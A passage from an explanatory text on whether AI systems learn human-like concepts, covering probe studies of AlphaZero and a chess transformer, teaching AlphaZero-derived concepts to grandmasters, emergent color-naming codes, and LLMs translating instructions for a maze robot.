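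The best-studied example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability and predicts the result of the game. A search uses the network to try out lines of play, and the network then trains on the search's choices and the results of the games. People still supplied some of the structure, since they invented chess and designed AlphaZero's input to list each type of piece separately, so the program did not have to learn to tell bishops from rooks.

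### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in the network at many points during its million training steps. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose engineers had written formulas for things like king safety. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. They trained a linear probe for each concept, layer and stage of training, using positions from human games. They scored most probes by r², which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

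For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so their later success reflects something the network learned. Accuracy often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, it rose quickly across the first ten or so of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off. One probe could tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that probes predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position with an r² above 0.75.

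Researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each piece, the best-fitting weights settled close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight or bishop three. Piece values became important early in training, and king safety and mobility later. This is probably the best evidence that a system can learn a human concept from the task alone. A queen can reach more squares than a knight, so any strong player has a reason to value it more.

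A second network, trained from a different random start, developed the concepts in a very similar way. But the networks did not always choose the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply 86% or 89%. Many experts consider the two replies equally good. Separately trained networks therefore seem more likely to develop similar concepts than to choose the same move when the choice makes little difference to the result.

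### What the probes missed

McGrath and colleagues report that some human concepts were nearly impossible to find, and that a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. The method may explain this, because it pushed each probe to use only a few of a layer's 16,384 activations, and information about pawns may be spread over many squares. Other concepts, including Stockfish's measure of threats, were easiest to read in the early layers and harder to read in later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read.

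In 12 extreme errors, the probe scored White's position much higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because the program's search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The two programs may therefore evaluate quiet positions alike but differ in the middle of an exchange.

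To look beyond named concepts, the team split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. Some were easy to recognise, such as a count of how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but most of those in later layers remained unexplained. The probes' accuracy had also levelled off in the later layers, which suggests that these layers compute things that were not on the list of human concepts. This evidence is correlational, since the team did not change the representations to test their effects.

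### Extracting concepts that human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the late layers for concepts that people might not have. They used the program's own choices instead of a list of human concepts:

1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably require something the program learned late in training.
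2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and several worse lines that it had considered.
3. They looked for a vector v that gave the chosen line a higher score at every step.

In symbols, the third step requires

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations at step t of the chosen line and of a worse one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Among the vectors that satisfy this, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, so most of them are zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros satisfies the condition as written, so in practice the method has to exclude it, for instance by requiring a minimum gap.)

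Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) works because it scores the chosen line higher, 5 to 3. The vector (0, 0, −1) also works, with scores of −1 and −4. A second comparison, between a chosen line of (1, 6, 3) and a worse one of (4, 2, 1), rules out the second vector but not the first. Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with several worse ones for this reason. When a plan is good because it avoids something, the vector must score the chosen line lower instead.

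Many of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's typical positions. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

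The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. From each set they derived a list of basic patterns, then tried to rebuild the concept's vector from the first k patterns on each list:

novelty = (error using patterns from human games) − (error using patterns from AlphaZero's games)

The researchers kept a concept only if this value was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

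The novelty score shows that a concept fits the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games, but a human player could still have had the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to known ones, and that describing it in existing words will make it sound familiar.

### Teaching grandmasters

The researchers then tested whether people could learn the concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's best players. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared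 a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The earlier version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which fits 7 of 16 instead.)

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Given the spread of gains and losses, the standard error should be at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. There was also no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues think the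 second explanation is less likely for players who routinely search for such moves, but they describe the study as a proof of concept.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. The trade was bad by the usual piece values but left White better off. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first and two of four afterwards.

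Strong players know every ingredient of that plan, but the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues suggest that people rely on rules of thumb, such as keeping the king safe and not giving up valuable pieces, while AlphaZero is more flexible about when these matter. If so, much of the difference lies in how the program extends familiar concepts to new positions. In one failed case, a player rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent could hold on to an extra pawn, whereas AlphaZero gave more weight to gaining space.

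### New to people but not beyond them

If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, then people can learn at least some of the concepts AlphaZero had that were new to them. That is evidence against the view that people can't understand anything that only a superhuman system knows. But it doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already kept only those that another version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Passing this test didn't guarantee that a person could learn a concept, but it made success more likely by removing concepts that were hard to learn this way.

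Many of the rejected candidates may have been noise, ideas that applied to a single position, or things that weaker versions of AlphaZero had already learned, so they aren't necessarily alien either.

It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues admit that even they do not always find it obvious what the puzzles for a concept have in common. A grandmaster can apply an idea to new positions without being able to state it, and may be using a related idea that gives the same moves.

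### A chess network that learned from examples

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a 2025 conference paper by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, reports that human concepts fade in the deeper layers of another chess network. The network is a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Ruoss and colleagues built it and trained it on positions from games people had played online, with Stockfish's evaluations as the answers. It therefore learned from examples and was not self-taught, although the answers came from a program and not from human players.

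Lomasov and colleagues trained probes for six concepts, such as control of the center, at four of the network's 18 layers. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but was typically 50–65% by layer 15, where guessing would give about 50%. Their conclusion that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable doesn't follow, because all the layers belong to one network with one level of skill. The last layers only need to keep what determines the choice of move, so a concept may fade because the network has already used it.

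AlphaZero also seems to keep such concepts deeper into its network. For themes from the same collection of test positions, the 2023 version of Schut and colleagues' study found that concept vectors in late layers gave the right ordering 90–92% of the time, though the two measures may not be fully comparable.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings don't help. Experts labelled 240 positions with the same six concepts. Probes trained on ordinary chess lost between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy, mostly less than the 10–20% drop given in the paper's summary. For knight outposts, where a knight sits safely deep in enemy territory, one method's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

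The probes may be part of the problem, because they can learn things that merely accompany a concept, as the horse probes did with fields and fences. Probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse for several concepts, but they had just 240 positions to learn from. Still, the network's own play drops from grandmaster level to near amateur level on Chess960, so some of what it learned doesn't carry over.

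### Codes that networks invent

Networks can also develop their own words. In a typical experiment, a speaker network receives a color and sends a word, and a listener network uses the word to pick out the color. The words mean nothing at first, and training adjusts both networks until the listener usually picks the right color.

Chaabouni and colleagues trained such a pair in 2021, as Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) recount in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*. The pair's codes were highly efficient, meaning they conveyed nearly as much about the colors as any code of the same complexity could. But the codes' color categories did not always resemble those of human languages.

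To see how common such codes might be, Carlsson and colleagues generated random ones, in which each word covered the colors around a central color chosen at random. They compared these with the color words of 110 languages. About 38% of the random codes were unlike any of the languages, yet these codes tended to be more efficient than the human ones. A code can therefore be very efficient and still divide colors differently from people.

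They then trained pairs of networks over many generations:

1. A new speaker learns from 300 examples of the previous speaker's words, which can't cover all 330 colors. A new listener then learns from the new speaker.
2. The two play the game together and both adjust.
3. The speaker names a sample of colors, and these become the examples for the next generation.

After at most 250 generations, the codes were efficient and tended to be closer to human languages than the random codes. Even networks that could use 100 words developed codes no more complex than human ones. Communication alone gave less clear results, as did learning across generations alone. Combining the two apparently made the codes more human-like, since a code then had to be both useful and easy for a newcomer to learn from incomplete examples.

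The match did not come from the task alone, though. The networks received each color as a point in CIELAB, a system of coordinates in which distances roughly follow the differences people see. The reward for a guess at distance d from the right color was

reward = e^(−0.001 d²)

A guess 10 units away from the correct color earned 0.90, and one 50 units away earned 0.08. The networks never saw a human color word, but they had something like human color vision built in. An agent with different sensors might learn different categories.

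Sharing categories with people doesn't guarantee a close match either. In *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, Guo, Chen and colleagues trained networks on pictures that people had labelled, and each category was represented by a short vector. One network could send its vector for a category, such as "apple", to another network that had never learned it. After a translation step, the second network made the right yes-or-no judgement about 73% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. But the similarities between the vectors correlated at only 0.14 and 0.29 with two models of how people organise meaning, even though people had chosen every category.

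### Translating instructions for a maze agent

An AI's private symbols would be less of a problem if a language model could translate human instructions into them. *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions into a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Internal Emergent Symbolic Representation?* (Ma, Nguyen and Xu, 2025) tested this with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's learning algorithm groups places into regions according to what the robot can reach from them, much as Konidaris and colleagues derived symbols from skills. The algorithm starts with a few large regions and splits them as the robot learns.

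Ma and colleagues took four of these maps from different stages of training. They gave each language model a description of the regions and their neighbours, and an instruction such as to go right past the wall, then up, then left. The model had to answer with a list of regions, such as 5, 11, 2, 3, 4. They scored how closely the list overlapped with lists that experts had written, with 1 meaning a perfect match. In a second task, the robot had to push a block into a pit and cross over it.

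| Language model | Maze, coarsest map | Maze, finest map | Pit, coarsest map | Pit, finest map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |

In the maze, translation got worse as the regions became smaller and more numerous. In the pit task, the second-coarsest map caused problems because it had one big region next to several small ones, so an instruction to go right did not specify which small region came next. A finer map removed this ambiguity. When 11 people wrote instructions in their own words, o3-mini's scores varied more, but the overall pattern was the same.

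Experts could write the correct lists, so people could understand the robot's regions. The study mainly tested the translators, which were early-2025 models that newer ones have far surpassed. The clearest failure came after the robot pushed the block into the pit. The robot could now cross where it couldn't before, but o3-mini didn't account for this, and its scores for the rest of the route were low on every map except the coarsest.
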